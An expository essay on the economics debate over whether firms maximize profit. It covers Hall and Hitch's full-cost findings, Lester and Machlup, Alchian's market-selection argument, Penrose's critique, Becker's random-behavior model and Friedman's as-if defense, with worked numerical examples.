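# Market selection and as-if profit maximization: the Alchian and Friedman argument about firms

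## What does it mean to say that a firm maximizes profit, and why was it doubted?

The theory of the firm explains how businesses set prices, hire workers and decide how much to produce. Its standard version assumes that a firm maximizes profit, meaning that it chooses the most profitable of all the actions open to it. Economists use this assumption to predict how prices and employment will respond to a new tax, a wage rise or an import duty. But few managers describe their work in these terms, and when economists asked them in the 1930s and 1940s, many turned out not to make the calculation at all. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 defended the assumption without relying on what managers think. They argued that competition removes firms that earn too little, so the survivors may behave much as the theory predicts, whatever their managers intended. This is an argument from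 market selection, the process by which some firms grow and others shrink or exit because of the profits they made.

### Price, cost and profit

A firm's profit is its revenue minus its cost. Revenue is the money it takes in from sales. Cost is what it gives up to make and sell its goods, and economists count an ordinary return on the owners' money as part of it. Marginal cost and marginal revenue are the amounts one more unit adds to cost and to revenue.

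Suppose a firm is the only seller in a local market where the price equals 100 minus the quantity it sells, and each unit costs 40 to make. If it sells Q units, its profit is Q × (100 − Q) − 40 × Q, or Q × (60 − Q). Profit is largest when Q is 30. The firm then charges 70, makes 30 on each unit and earns 900. Selling 29 units at 71, or 31 at 69, would earn 899.

The firm can reach the same answer by asking whether each additional unit is worth selling. To sell one more, it must lower the price on all the others too, so marginal revenue is less than the price. The thirtieth unit adds 41 to revenue and the thirty-first adds only 39. Since each costs 40, the firm should stop at thirty. This is the rule that marginal revenue should equal marginal cost, and economists call the body of theory built on it "marginalism".

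If the firm also pays a rent of 300, however much it sells, its profit drops to 600, but its best price is still 70, because the rent is the same at every quantity. Fixed costs affect whether the firm should stay in business, but not what it should charge while it does. Much of the later dispute was about this distinction.

If anybody can open a similar firm and produce at a cost of 40 a unit, with no rent to pay, firms enter when the price is above 40 and leave when it is below. The price therefore settles at 40, and buyers take 60 units. Each firm is then too small to move the price and treats it as given. This is a competitive equilibrium, a state in which every firm produces its most profitable amount at the going price, supply equals demand, and nobody gains by entering or leaving.

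All this assumes that the firm knows its demand. If it does not, it can at best maximize expected profit, the average of the possible profits weighted by their probabilities. If a second shop is equally likely to gain 500 or lose 300, its expected profit is 100, but its realized profit, the profit it actually makes, will be either 500 or minus 300. A careful owner uses expected profit to make decisions, but whether the owner can pay the rent depends on realized profit.

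### What businessmen said about their prices

In the late 1930s a group of Oxford economists began inviting businessmen to talk about their decisions. R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published the results on pricing in *Price Theory and Business Behaviour* (1939). They put a questionnaire to 38 businessmen and went through the answers in interviews. The sample consisted of 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders, according to Miyasaka's (宮坂) Japanese translation of the article in *フル・コスト・プリンシプル研究（2）*. Hall and Hitch had met many of the businessmen through personal introductions, and warned that the group was too small and too skewed for percentages to be meaningful.

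Most of these firms followed what Hall and Hitch called the "full cost" principle. A firm took the direct cost of a unit (chiefly materials and labor), added a percentage to cover overheads such as rent, and then added a customary margin for profit, often 10 percent. In the example above, a firm that expects to sell 30 units would add 10 per unit for rent, arrive at a full cost of 50, add a tenth and charge 55. It would sell 45 units and make a profit of 375, whereas it would have made 600 at a price of 70. A different margin could produce a price of 70, but Hall and Hitch accepted that a firm following such a rule would maximize its profit only by accident.

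As Hall and Hitch read it, the theory required a businessman to make some estimate of how his sales respond to price, and then try to equate marginal revenue with marginal cost. A blog post, *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013), reprints their report that many of their informants, perhaps most, made no effort "even implicitly" to estimate either the response of demand or marginal cost, and that most of those who did thought the figures had little to do with pricing. The post also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in the same year as Hall and Hitch that businessmen expected anyone who priced by close calculation at the margin to go bankrupt. This was reasonable if they took such pricing to mean charging marginal cost, since a shop that charged 40 would never pay its rent, but the theory recommends that a firm with a market to itself charge 70.

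Many of the informants' reasons for their habit concerned profit. They did not know their customers' tastes or how rivals would react. They feared that competitors would match a price cut and ignore a price rise. Changing prices was expensive, and it annoyed salesmen and buyers. Firms also had motives other than profit. Eight had something close to a moral objection to selling below cost, and several believed that full cost was the right price.

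Hall and Hitch drew the fear about rivals as a "kinked" demand curve. If the firm raises its price above the current level, it loses many customers because its rivals don't follow, and if it cuts its price, it gains few because they do. Marginal revenue therefore drops abruptly at the current price, so that price remains the most profitable over a wide range of marginal costs. Mongin (1997) points out in *The Marginalist Controversy* that the diagram explains rigid prices only if firms maximize profit and have a view of their demand, and Hall and Hitch had just denied that firms have such a view.

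The evidence was also less uniform than its reputation suggests. In Miyasaka's translation, 12 of the 38 firms always kept to full cost, 15 normally did, three did in principle and eight did not. Of the 18 firms in the "normally" and "in principle" groups, 12 would cut their prices below full cost if trade became very bad. Of the eight that did not adhere, one behaved more or less as the textbooks describe, and four habitually cut prices because they believed sales would rise enough to make this profitable. So demand did affect pricing, though for many of these firms only when business was poor.

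### Wages, and the driver who does not calculate

The American economist Richard Lester came to similar doubts by studying the labor market. In the theory, a firm hires until another worker adds as much to cost as to revenue, so a rise in wages should lead it to employ fewer people. Around 1940 a minimum wage raised labor costs in the American South relative to the North, but employment in some of the affected industries then grew faster in the South. In *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems* (1946), Lester used a questionnaire to ask companies how they responded when their relative costs rose. Mongin gives their answers in order of frequency: they made production more efficient, brought in labor-saving equipment, tried harder to sell, changed their prices or products, and, least often, reduced output and employment.

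The top answer may be more damaging to the theory than the bottom one. If a firm can find savings after wages rise, those savings were presumably available before, and a firm that maximized profit would already have made them. The employment figures are weaker evidence, because demand for Southern goods may have been growing for other reasons.

Fritz Machlup answered both Lester and the Oxford economists in *Marginal Analysis and Empirical Research* (1946). He distrusted questionnaires, which in his view produced unrepresentative samples and answers of uncertain meaning. He also argued that the findings counted only against the simplest textbook case, short-run maximization under perfect competition, and were compatible with almost any other marginalist model. For example, a full-cost formula might help a cartel discipline its members or help a firm judge how strongly its buyers respond to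 price. According to Fonseca's *The Maximization Debates*, Machlup also suggested that a routine may have been the most profitable procedure when the firm adopted it, and that the firm may not have revised it since.

People remember Machlup's reply mainly for an analogy. A theory of overtaking on a highway needs the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the available acceleration. A real driver sizes up the situation and overtakes without solving any equations. Machlup thought it would be as odd to reject marginal analysis because businessmen could not state their marginal costs as to reject the theory of overtaking for this reason.

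Two decades later, in *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) explained what he thought the analogy justified. One can predict that fog will slow traffic, but not that it will slow a particular driver, and the prediction about traffic holds only when there are many cars on the road. Similarly, an economist can use price theory to predict the direction in which cotton prices will move after a wage rise, but not the price itself, and can make at most a tentative guess about any one company. Machlup also retracted a 1946 sentence saying that the theory explained the actions of real businessmen by the costs and revenues they "perceived or fancied". By 1967 he regarded the firm in competitive price theory as only a link in an argument from a change in conditions to a change in prices.

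The analogy shows that good decisions don't require conscious arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the driver's judgment should be any good. Drivers practice overtaking constantly and learn quickly when they have misjudged it, whereas a firm that charges 55 when it could charge 70 makes a profit of 375 and may never find out that it could have made 225 more. Mongin objects that limiting the theory to predictions about the direction of change doesn't answer Lester either, because much of what Lester and the Oxford economists had disputed was predictions of that kind, about what happens to employment when wages rise or to prices when demand falls.

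Most of the profession nevertheless regarded the matter as settled by about 1955. The turning point in America was Richard Heflebower's *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, a 1953 conference paper published in 1955. Heflebower noted that surveys covering many industries tended to find full-cost pricing, while close studies of single industries usually did not. He thought the evidence for full-cost pricing was strongest where firms colluded or followed a dominant price leader. He also found that margins moved roughly with the business cycle, and he took this as evidence for the marginalists, since it showed that demand affected margins. Mongin considers this inference much too quick. Under marginal theory, the margin as a share of the price should exactly equal one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. At a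 price of 70 in the example, the margin is 30/70 and the elasticity is 70/30, as the formula requires. Heflebower could have tested this formula on his data, at least roughly, but did not.

Full-cost pricing remained common. Altomonte (2015) reported a survey of more than 14,000 European firms in which about three quarters of those that set their own prices did so by adding a markup to total cost. Nubbemeyer (2010), in *A Reconsideration of Full-Cost Pricing*, argues that the marginalists won by making their theory general enough to absorb the full-cost principle, not by producing convincing evidence for their theory. That seems fair, because an economist who is free to assume what demand curve a firm has in mind can make nearly any price look profit-maximizing.

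### Selection without calculation

The Oxford discussions also produced a different kind of defense. In a 1939 passage that Fonseca quotes, Roy Harrod, a member of the group, compared new business procedures to mutations in nature. Some may supplant others because they lead to better results, even if nobody can show that they are rational. Harrod wrote that they may have begun by accident, but "it would not be by accident that they are still used".

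In general, selection requires that the members of a population differ (variation), that they keep their differences or pass them on to successors (retention), and that these differences affect which members survive or multiply (differential survival). When these conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes even if no individual member does.

Suppose a hundred towns each have one shop, which faces the demand of the earlier example and pays the rent of 300. In fifty of them the owner adds 10 percent to the unit cost of 40 and charges 44. These shops sell 56 units and make 224 before rent, which is too little to pay it, so they close. In the other fifty the owner adds 75 percent, perhaps because his father did, and charges 70. After the closures, the average price has risen from 57 to 70 and every remaining shop charges the profit-maximizing price, although no owner has calculated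 that price or changed his own. An owner who charged 55 would also have survived, which is one reason the argument needs more care than this example gives it.

Learning inside firms can also produce these figures. An owner who loses money at 44 might try 60, see the improvement, and go on to 70. The average price then rises because owners have changed their rules, without any shop closing. Learning requires someone to notice results and act on them. Selection works without this, but only if firms keep their rules long enough for the results to take effect, and if poor results shrink or close them. An economist who sees only the average price cannot tell whether learning or selection raised it.

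The surveys had cast doubt on whether managers calculate the price that maximizes profit. Machlup had replied that the theory does not require them to, but he did not explain what else would lead firms to that price. Alchian and Friedman both answered that competition would, and that a theory that treats managers as though they calculate could therefore still predict well.

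## How can a market select profitable firms when nobody knows what will pay?

Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a manager who cannot foresee the results of his actions has no profit-maximizing price to calculate, and that economists need not assume that he tries to find one. To predict how an industry will change, economists need to know only which kinds of firm will make money, because those firms stay in business.

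### Choosing between uncertain profits

Suppose the shopkeeper in the earlier example can either open a second shop, which is equally likely to gain 500 or lose 300, or enlarge his present one, which is equally likely to add 60 or 120. The second shop makes more money if trade is good, and the enlargement makes more if trade is bad. Advice to "maximize profit" does not tell him which to choose, because each action has a range of possible profits, the ranges overlap, and he learns only afterwards which profit he got. Alchian took this argument from the economist Gerhard Tintner and considered it the only really damaging attack on the standard method. He thought it made sense to ask which range of outcomes is best, but not which range is the maximum.

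If the shopkeeper chooses the highest expected profit, he should open the second shop, which has an expected profit of 100, compared with 90 for the enlargement. Alchian objected that this rule ignores the spread of the outcomes, which matters to a shopkeeper whom a loss of 300 would bankrupt. But he overstated the point when he called profit maximization meaningless under uncertainty, because "choose the highest expected profit" is a definite instruction, wise or not. The harder problem is that the shopkeeper needs to know the probabilities and be able to work with them. Alchian counted both poor foresight and the inability to solve problems with a great many variables as sources of uncertainty.

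Alchian had faced this difficulty in practice. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, connects Alchian's paper with his work at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Alchian tested the formulas that aircraft makers used to predict how much labor a run of planes would need, and found an average error of 25 percent for a run of 1,000 planes. If the estimated costs of two programs differed by less than the likely error, a planner had no sound basis for choosing between them.

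### Survival on realized profit

In Alchian's account, a firm survives if its realized profit is positive, which need not be the maximum possible. It can achieve this by doing better than its actual competitors, however far they all fall short of the best anyone could do. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to bold and lucky people rather than careful ones who gather facts.

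A firm may change to fit its circumstances, which Alchian called adaptation. Or it may stay the same and happen to fit them, in which case he said the environment had "adopted" it. Plants grow toward the sunny side of a building without wanting light, because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. To see how much adoption could do alone, Alchian temporarily assumed that nobody in business had any foresight or motive.

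Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so before long the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If somebody moves the gasoline to another road, drivers stranded on that road can go on, and the traffic shifts even though nobody has changed his route. An economist who knows where the gasoline is can predict these traffic patterns without knowing anything about the drivers.

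The example works only if some travelers took the right road. With thousands of travelers and a handful of roads, this is nearly certain, but firms have far more options. Alchian pointed out that if enough people bet at random at a race meeting, someone will pick all eight winners. With ten horses in each race, there are 100 million possible combinations, so this would take a very large number of people.

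The economist must also know where the gasoline is. For firms, that would mean knowing what the best possible firm looks like, which economists seldom do. Alchian thought they needed to know only which existing firms a change would help relative to the others. His main example was a rise in wages.

Suppose half the firms in an industry each use eight workers and two machines, and the other half each use four workers and six machines to make the same weekly output. A worker and a machine each cost 10 a week, so every firm's weekly cost is 100. If the wage rises to 12, the cost rises to 116 for the firms with eight workers and to 108 for those with four. If competition then leaves the price of a week's output at 110, the firms with eight workers lose money and close. The industry used to have three workers for every two machines, and it now has two for every three. No firm has replaced a worker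 with a machine, and every businessman could have truthfully told an interviewer that he does not adjust his labor force when wages rise.

Alchian concluded that the kind of questionnaires economists had been using could not show whether marginal analysis was valid, and suggested in a footnote that this settled Lester's dispute with Machlup. It settles part of the dispute, because what Lester's businessmen said about their own firms is compatible with the prediction about the industry. But Lester had also reported that employment in some Southern industries grew after their relative labor costs rose, and those figures were about industries. Alchian's version of the theory also makes its predictions for a later date, after enough firms have closed or grown, and he said only that the new conditions would have to last "very long".

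### Luck and long-lived firms

Alchian argued that chance could be the main reason some firms have prospered for generations, and he illustrated this with a game from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. The winner of the first toss leads by a point, and each pair plays until the scores are level again. Alchian reported that "a hundred-odd" pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand.

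These figures can be checked, because the chance that a pair has not drawn level after N tosses is approximately √(2/(πN)). The formula gives 0.40 for four tosses, where the exact answer is 0.375, and it becomes more accurate as N grows. Ten years of play is about 105 million tosses, which gives a chance of 0.000078. Of a million pairs, about 78 would still be playing after ten years and about 8 after a thousand. Both numbers are smaller than Alchian's, but they support his point equally well.

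Half the pairs finish after two tosses, and more than 99 percent finish on the first day. Yet a pair that has lasted ten years has a 71 percent chance of lasting another ten. By then the leader is on average nearly 13,000 points ahead and can lose many tosses in a row without losing the lead. Older pairs are less likely to finish soon even though the game involves no skill, so a lower failure rate among old firms does not by itself show that they have better managers.

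Alchian concluded that we cannot infer luck or skill from a firm's hundred years in business until we know how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. Suppose that one player in 1,000 of the million pairs has a slight skill and wins 51 percent of the tosses. Two percent of those pairs, or about 20, never draw level. A pair with a skilled player is more than 250 times as likely as any other pair to be playing after ten years, but such pairs are so rare that about four in five of the remaining pairs have survived by luck. If every pair had a skilled player, about 20,000 would remain. Alchian remarked that one might even say there are too few long-lived firms in the real world for chance to explain, though he gave no count of them.

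### Imitation, innovation and trial and error

Alchian believed that people in business act with aims, and he brought those aims into his argument in the second half of the paper. They want positive profits but cannot work out how to get them, so they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He explained customary markups, following a rival's price and "proper" advertising policies as imitation that had become rules. The full-cost pricing that Hall and Hitch found fits this account, although Alchian doubted that a firm could really follow it as a rule. A firm can set a price meant to cover its costs, but whether the price does cover them depends on how much customers buy. He compared the attempt to controlling a car's speed by moving the speedometer needle.

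Copying also protects managers from blame, because people more readily forgive those who fail by following convention than those who fail by experimenting. Firms still innovate, sometimes by copying badly. A shop that imitates a successful rival but gets a detail wrong may do better because of the mistake, and other shops may then copy it. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. But as the coin game suggests, a firm that copies a lucky survivor may copy nothing of value. Firms must also be able to tell what the successful firm did, and the economist Sidney Winter later questioned how successful behavior gets passed on.

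Firms can also learn by trial and error, and economists often assumed that this would eventually lead them to maximum profit. Alchian said this requires two conditions. The firm must be able to classify a trial as a success or a failure, which means comparing its result with what other actions would have produced. It must also be able to reach the best position through a series of improvements, without ever having to do worse on the way. He illustrated the second condition with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Alchian thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against these conditions holding in economic life. In a changing market, firms can't make the comparison that the first condition requires, because a firm that raises its price and earns more cannot tell whether the new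 price or better trade caused the increase.

He therefore warned that an economist who expects firms to converge on the optimum "may be pushing his luck too far". The warning applies even to predictions about the direction of change. In the earlier example, each shop is alone in its town, with demand equal to 100 minus the price, a unit cost of 40 and a rent of 300. Suppose the owners never change their prices. If the unit cost rises to 50, the most profitable price rises from 70 to 75.

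Suppose first that half the shops charge 55 and half charge 66. After the cost increase, the shops charging 55 close because they can no longer pay their rent, and the average price rises from 60.50 to 66. The theory correctly predicts the rise, although no shop charged the best price. But if half the shops charge 70 and half charge 94, the increase closes the shops charging 94, and the average price falls from 82 to 70. How far we can trust such a prediction depends on how close firms were to the optimum before the change, a point Alchian made about taxes and minimum wages.

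Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to publish, was less cautious. He argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that have completely or almost completely optimized their position will survive in the long run. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, quotes Enke's conclusion that economists can then make predictions for the whole industry as if every firm knew how to secure the greatest long-run profit. Friedman made this stronger claim famous in 1953.

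### Where the competition comes from

Enke's conclusion depended on active competition, and in 1952 Edith Penrose, a former student of Machlup's, asked what would produce it. A blog post, *Economics and Biology* (2020), reprints the core of her argument. Darwin observed that organisms tend to multiply geometrically, yet the numbers of any species stay more or less constant. He inferred that more are born than can survive, so they must struggle for existence. Firms do not reproduce, so there will be more of them than can survive only if people keep starting them, and Penrose thought that people start them to make money. If everyone acts at random, nothing ensures that anybody will open a second shop in a town where the first is making 600. If nobody does, the first shop survives whether or not its owner has found the best price.

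She also pointed out that firms respond to uncertainty by trying to change the conditions that cause it. To predict which firms will survive, an economist would have to foresee these responses, other firms' responses to them, and so on. Tokumaru reports that she thought economists knew far too little to do this. The travelers example avoids this problem because the gasoline stays where it is whatever the travelers do. According to Garcia Gojon's *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (2023), she also objected that an economist who could tell which firms would survive would have to know how to make a profit.

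Penrose objected partly to the comparison with biology itself. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, emphasizes a political side of her article that later commentators ignored. Penrose thought such analogies gave the growth of large firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from human decisions and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller's remark that the growth of a large business is merely a survival of the fittest.

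Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not need the biological analogy. Levallois quotes him explaining that an earlier draft did not include it and that readers of that draft had urged him to add it. Garcia Gojon reports that he also distinguished between knowing the conditions for survival and knowing how to meet them in a particular case. This seems right, since one can know that lower costs will help a firm survive a wage rise without knowing how to lower them. According to *The Maximization Debates*, he answered her main objection by charging that she had confused intended profits with realized ones, which keep a firm in business whether or not it was seeking them.

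That explains which firms survive once competition exists, but Penrose had asked why competition should exist. People can create it without maximizing profits. People who open shops where they see others doing well would add to competition, and they already appear in the second half of Alchian's paper. Even people who open shops because they enjoy being their own boss would create enough competition if there were enough of them. Penrose's objection is therefore much stronger against the model in which everybody acts at random than against the full theory, in which the strength of competition is an empirical question.

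In a student conference paper, Garcia Gojon models two firms that each pick at random one of nine combinations of inputs and outputs. A new firm, which also picks at random, replaces any firm that makes a loss, while a firm that at least breaks even carries on unchanged. He calculates that both firms end up earning the maximum profit in 16 percent of cases, earning a smaller profit in 52 percent, and breaking even in 32 percent. He regards this as a refutation of Alchian, but Alchian had not claimed that survivors reach the maximum. The result also depends on the limit of two firms. No third firm can enter with a better combination and take the survivors' business, so nothing forces them to improve.

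### Order from budgets alone

Random behavior can also produce orderly results when nobody goes out of business. The economist Gary Becker showed this for consumers in 1962. Suppose each household has 100 to spend on bread and cloth, which both cost 5 a unit. It picks the share to spend on bread at random, with every share equally likely. The average share is one half, so households buy an average of 10 units of bread. If the price of bread doubles to 10, they still spend an average of 50 on it, which now buys only 5 units. Peck (2006) writes average demand as the average share times income, divided by the price, so average demand must fall when the price rises.

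Average bread purchases fall even when households are compensated for the higher price. Suppose each household now receives 150, just enough to buy the old average of 10 units of bread and 10 of cloth. On average it spends 75 on bread and gets 7.5 units. Sundstrom (2014) explains that the price change has pivoted the set of purchases that households can afford, so a random choice from that set contains less bread on average, though a particular household may well buy more.

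Becker also considered households that try to keep buying what they bought before, as Peck (2004) notes. When bread becomes more expensive and nobody compensates them, households that used to spend their whole budget on a lot of bread can no longer afford their old purchases and have to change what they buy.

This is a problem for anyone who treats downward-sloping demand as evidence that consumers choose rationally. Becker wrote, in a passage reprinted by the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, that households behave as if they were rational and also "as if" they were irrational, because the main evidence for the first claim supports the second equally well. Data on individuals can help distinguish the two, since a person who chooses at random will often contradict their earlier choices. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments on demand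 that used Becker's random consumer as an alternative hypothesis.

Becker extended the argument to firms, whose resources eventually run out if they keep losing money. Israel Kirzner objected in the same year, according to *The Maximization Debates*, that prices themselves result from what buyers and sellers do. Becker's households respond at random to a price that comes from somewhere else. If firms behave irrationally too, their behavior will affect prices, and the wrong firms may keep making profits.

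Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a market experiment with computer programs that submitted random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid reaches the lowest ask. Each buyer had a value, the most the good was worth to it, and each seller had a cost. In one version the programs ignored these figures. In the other, no buyer could bid more than its value and no seller could ask less than its cost. This constraint alone brought allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained, close to 100 percent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of such an auction comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

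The constraint helps by preventing every trade in which the buyer values the good at less than the seller's cost. If a buyer who values a good at 50 pays 120 to a seller whose cost is 90, for example, the trade wastes 40. The auction also gives priority to high bids and low asks, which tend to come from buyers with high values and sellers with low costs. Selection plays no part in the result, since no program goes out of business or multiplies, and all of them follow the same rule throughout. In Alchian's model, a firm that runs out of money leaves the industry, and the average changes as firms leave. In these models, a shortage of money only limits what a participant can do next, so the effect appears at once and the participants stay the same.

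The constraint does not come entirely from the market, though, because an auctioneer does not know what a good is worth to a buyer and cannot stop her from overpaying. A human buyer refuses to overpay because she knows the value and cares about the loss, so the rule gives the programs a little of the self-interest they were supposed to lack. The high efficiency also depended on letting traders keep drawing new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* found that without this feature, refusing to trade at a loss was no longer enough to make the auction efficient. Learning then raised efficiency sharply, whereas it had slightly reduced it in the original set-up.

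Efficient trading does not guarantee competitive prices either. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued in 1997 that the average price among these random traders is close to the equilibrium price only when the supply and demand curves have suitable shapes. Suppose ten buyers each value a unit at 100, and twenty sellers can each supply one at a cost of 40. Half the sellers will find no buyer, so the competitive price is 40. Random traders can trade at any price between 40 and 100, and their average price will be well above 40, even if all ten buyers get a unit and efficiency is 100 percent. A seller trying to win a sale would undercut the others and push the price toward 40, but the programs do not adjust their offers when they fail to sell.

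## What did Friedman add, and does behaving as if maximizing mean having a goal?

Alchian believed that selection let economists predict how industries change without assuming that firms maximize profit. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used selection to defend that assumption. He proposed that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were trying to maximize their expected returns and knew everything they needed to succeed. A manager who has never heard of marginal cost doesn't contradict this hypothesis, because it concerns what firms do, not how they decide. But two managers who charge the same price for different reasons may respond differently when conditions change, and it is not obvious that either has profit as a goal.

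### The argument from selection

Friedman made the argument in a single paragraph. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The immediate cause of a firm's behavior can be anything, including habit or chance.
2. When this cause happens to produce behavior consistent with rational and informed maximization of returns, the firm prospers and acquires resources with which to expand.
3. When it does not, the firm tends to lose resources, and it can stay in existence only if somebody adds resources from outside.
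4. Therefore the firms that remain in business behave, at least approximately, as if they maximized expected returns.

The first premise explains why the surveys of businessmen did not trouble Friedman. He thought that asking businessmen how they make decisions tests economic theory about as well as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long tests a theory of longevity. A businessman may be wrong about what kept him in business, just as an old man may be wrong about which of his habits kept him alive.

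The third premise is false of some firms. The shop that charges 55 in the earlier example does not maximize its profit, but it makes 375 after paying its rent, so it gains resources. The only shop in a town can pay its rent at any price from 46 to 94. The premise holds only if a rival will take business from a shop that does not maximize its profit, and Friedman does not mention rivals in his paragraph.

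The second premise has a different problem. In a footnote, Friedman accepted the point, made by Tintner and Alchian, that nobody can deliberately maximize realized profit in advance. He therefore wrote of "expected returns", which could mean either the average amount of money a firm would receive or the average value its owner would place on the possible outcomes. He set this issue aside as not basic to his subject, but it matters to the argument from selection because firms pay their bills out of realized profit.

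Suppose 100 shopkeepers with no savings face the earlier choice between opening a second shop and enlarging the first, and 50 choose each. If half the second shops fail, their 25 owners go bankrupt, while everyone who enlarged a shop survives. Opening a second shop had the higher expected profit, but two thirds of the survivors enlarged their first shop instead. An owner who dreads bankruptcy could be said to maximize his own expected returns by enlarging, but then the hypothesis can't predict his choice unless we know beforehand how much he dreads bankruptcy.

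Friedman corrected himself while stating the conclusion. He first wrote that natural selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis that firms behave as if they maximize their returns. He then said that, given natural selection, economists could accept the hypothesis largely on the judgment that it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". The second version is more careful, but economists must still judge whether a firm has to maximize its returns to survive, and the only shop in a town does not have to.

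It is also unclear how literally Friedman meant the comparison with biology, since he put "natural selection" in quotation marks the first time he used it. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, counts 173 uses of such marks in the essay's 41 pages. He complains that Friedman uses them to warn readers not to take a word in its usual sense without saying what sense he intends.

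### The leaf and the billiard player

Friedman led up to this argument with two comparisons, the first of which is a hypothesis about where leaves grow on a tree. If each leaf sought as much sunlight as it could get, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free position, leaves would be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north. The difference would be smaller or absent if the tree stood on the northern slope of a hill or something shaded its south side. These predictions are correct, although leaves don't seek, know or move. They hold because sunlight helps leaves grow, so leaves grow more densely, or more of them survive, where there is more of it. Alchian had used a similar example, and Friedman noted that he had thought of his own independently.

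Friedman's second comparison, which he had already used in a 1948 paper with the statistician Leonard Savage, is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, judged the angles exactly by eye and did the calculations almost instantly. If we asked him how he does it, he might say that he "just figures it out". Friedman trusted the hypothesis anyway, because a player who could not somehow reach essentially the same result would not be an expert.

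Neither the leaf nor the billiard player does any mathematics, but the player wants to make the shot and has learned how by correcting his misses over years of practice. If somebody moves a ball, he plays a different shot. The leaf, as Friedman describes it, has no aim and learns nothing. If a new building shades the south side of the tree, the leaves there stay where they are, and the pattern changes only as some die and others grow elsewhere.

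Becoming an expert at billiards is also harder than staying in business. An expert has to beat other good players, while the shop in the example can survive with a price 24 too high or too low. So we can infer less about a firm's prices from its survival than about a player's shots from his reputation.

A businessman, like the player, has aims and can learn. But under the first premise his behavior may have any cause, so the argument is supposed to work even if he resembles the leaf. The player example therefore makes the hypothesis about firms seem more plausible than its premises allow, because it brings to mind people who try to do well and improve with practice. Lagueux (1998), in *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie*, warns economists about this kind of confusion and illustrates it partly with two of Friedman's examples. He distinguishes arguments that rely strictly on natural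 selection from "crypto-teleological" ones, which rely on an unacknowledged purpose. He considers the second kind closer to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which organisms acquire useful traits during their lives and pass them on.

### The record of predictions

Friedman gave selection less weight as evidence than the record of the profit-maximization hypothesis in use. Economists had applied it to countless problems, and experience had repeatedly failed to contradict it. He admitted that this record was "extremely hard to document", because it was scattered through memoranda, articles and monographs, most of which were not meant to test the hypothesis. As indirect evidence, he pointed out that economists had used the hypothesis for a long time and that no coherent alternative had won wide acceptance.

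This is itself an argument from survival, and it has the same weakness as inferring skill from a firm's hundred years in business. We need to know how hard it was for a bad hypothesis to last that long. Earlier in the essay, Friedman wrote that economists find it slow and difficult to weed out unsuccessful hypotheses, which "are always cropping up again". The philosopher Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, points to other passages, overlooked by most readers, in which Friedman accepted that tradition and a scientist's background influence which hypotheses are accepted. For example, he thought an economist would accept a hypothesis that agreed with the rest of economics on less evidence than a sociologist would need. A hypothesis can therefore last a long time without predicting especially well.

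Friedman also acknowledged, in a footnote, that Lester had cited two cases in which employment did not respond as the theory implied. One followed the Papen plan, a German government program of 1932 to increase employment, and the other followed changes in American minimum-wage laws. Friedman complained that, of the other papers in the dispute, only a short comment by George Stigler had discussed this evidence. The complaint was fair, and he was right that Lester's figures mattered more than what businessmen said about marginal cost. But he did not discuss the figures himself before writing of the hypothesis's "repeated failure" to be contradicted.

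Even a record of correct predictions may not favor maximization over its rivals, as Becker later showed with households that choose at random. A correct prediction supports maximization only if the rival hypotheses would have predicted something else.

### Assumptions that need not be true

The essay is best known for Friedman's argument that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. This argument does not depend on selection. His example was the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum. It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the air at sea level presses on the ball at about 15 pounds per square inch. It fails badly for a feather dropped through the same air. We therefore have to decide whether to use the formula by finding out how well it predicts in each kind of case, not by measuring the air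 pressure.

One can accept Friedman's view of assumptions without believing anything about selection. His view also covers falling balls, and nobody thinks selection explains how they fall. Someone who insists that assumptions should be true can still accept the selection argument, since an economist can check its assumptions, such as that firms which lose money close.

Mäki argues that the comparison with a vacuum is also misleading. Physicists assume a vacuum to leave out the air and study gravity alone. The assumption that firms maximize profit adds a motive, like the assumption that the earth pulls on the ball. The economic equivalent of the vacuum would be to assume that no other motive, such as fairness or reputation, has any effect. The distinction matters because nobody doubted that gravity acts on the ball, but Hall, Hitch and Lester doubted that businessmen make the calculations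 the theory describes.

Selection could nevertheless make the hypothesis more useful by helping to specify when it works. Friedman called such a specification an essential part of any hypothesis, but for firms he said only that the range of circumstances was wide. The argument from selection implies more precisely that maximization should predict best where unprofitable firms soon close, and worse where their owners can afford to support them or where firms have no rivals. To use this answer, an economist must find out how quickly unprofitable firms close, although Friedman had hoped to make it unnecessary to examine the theory's mechanism in this way.

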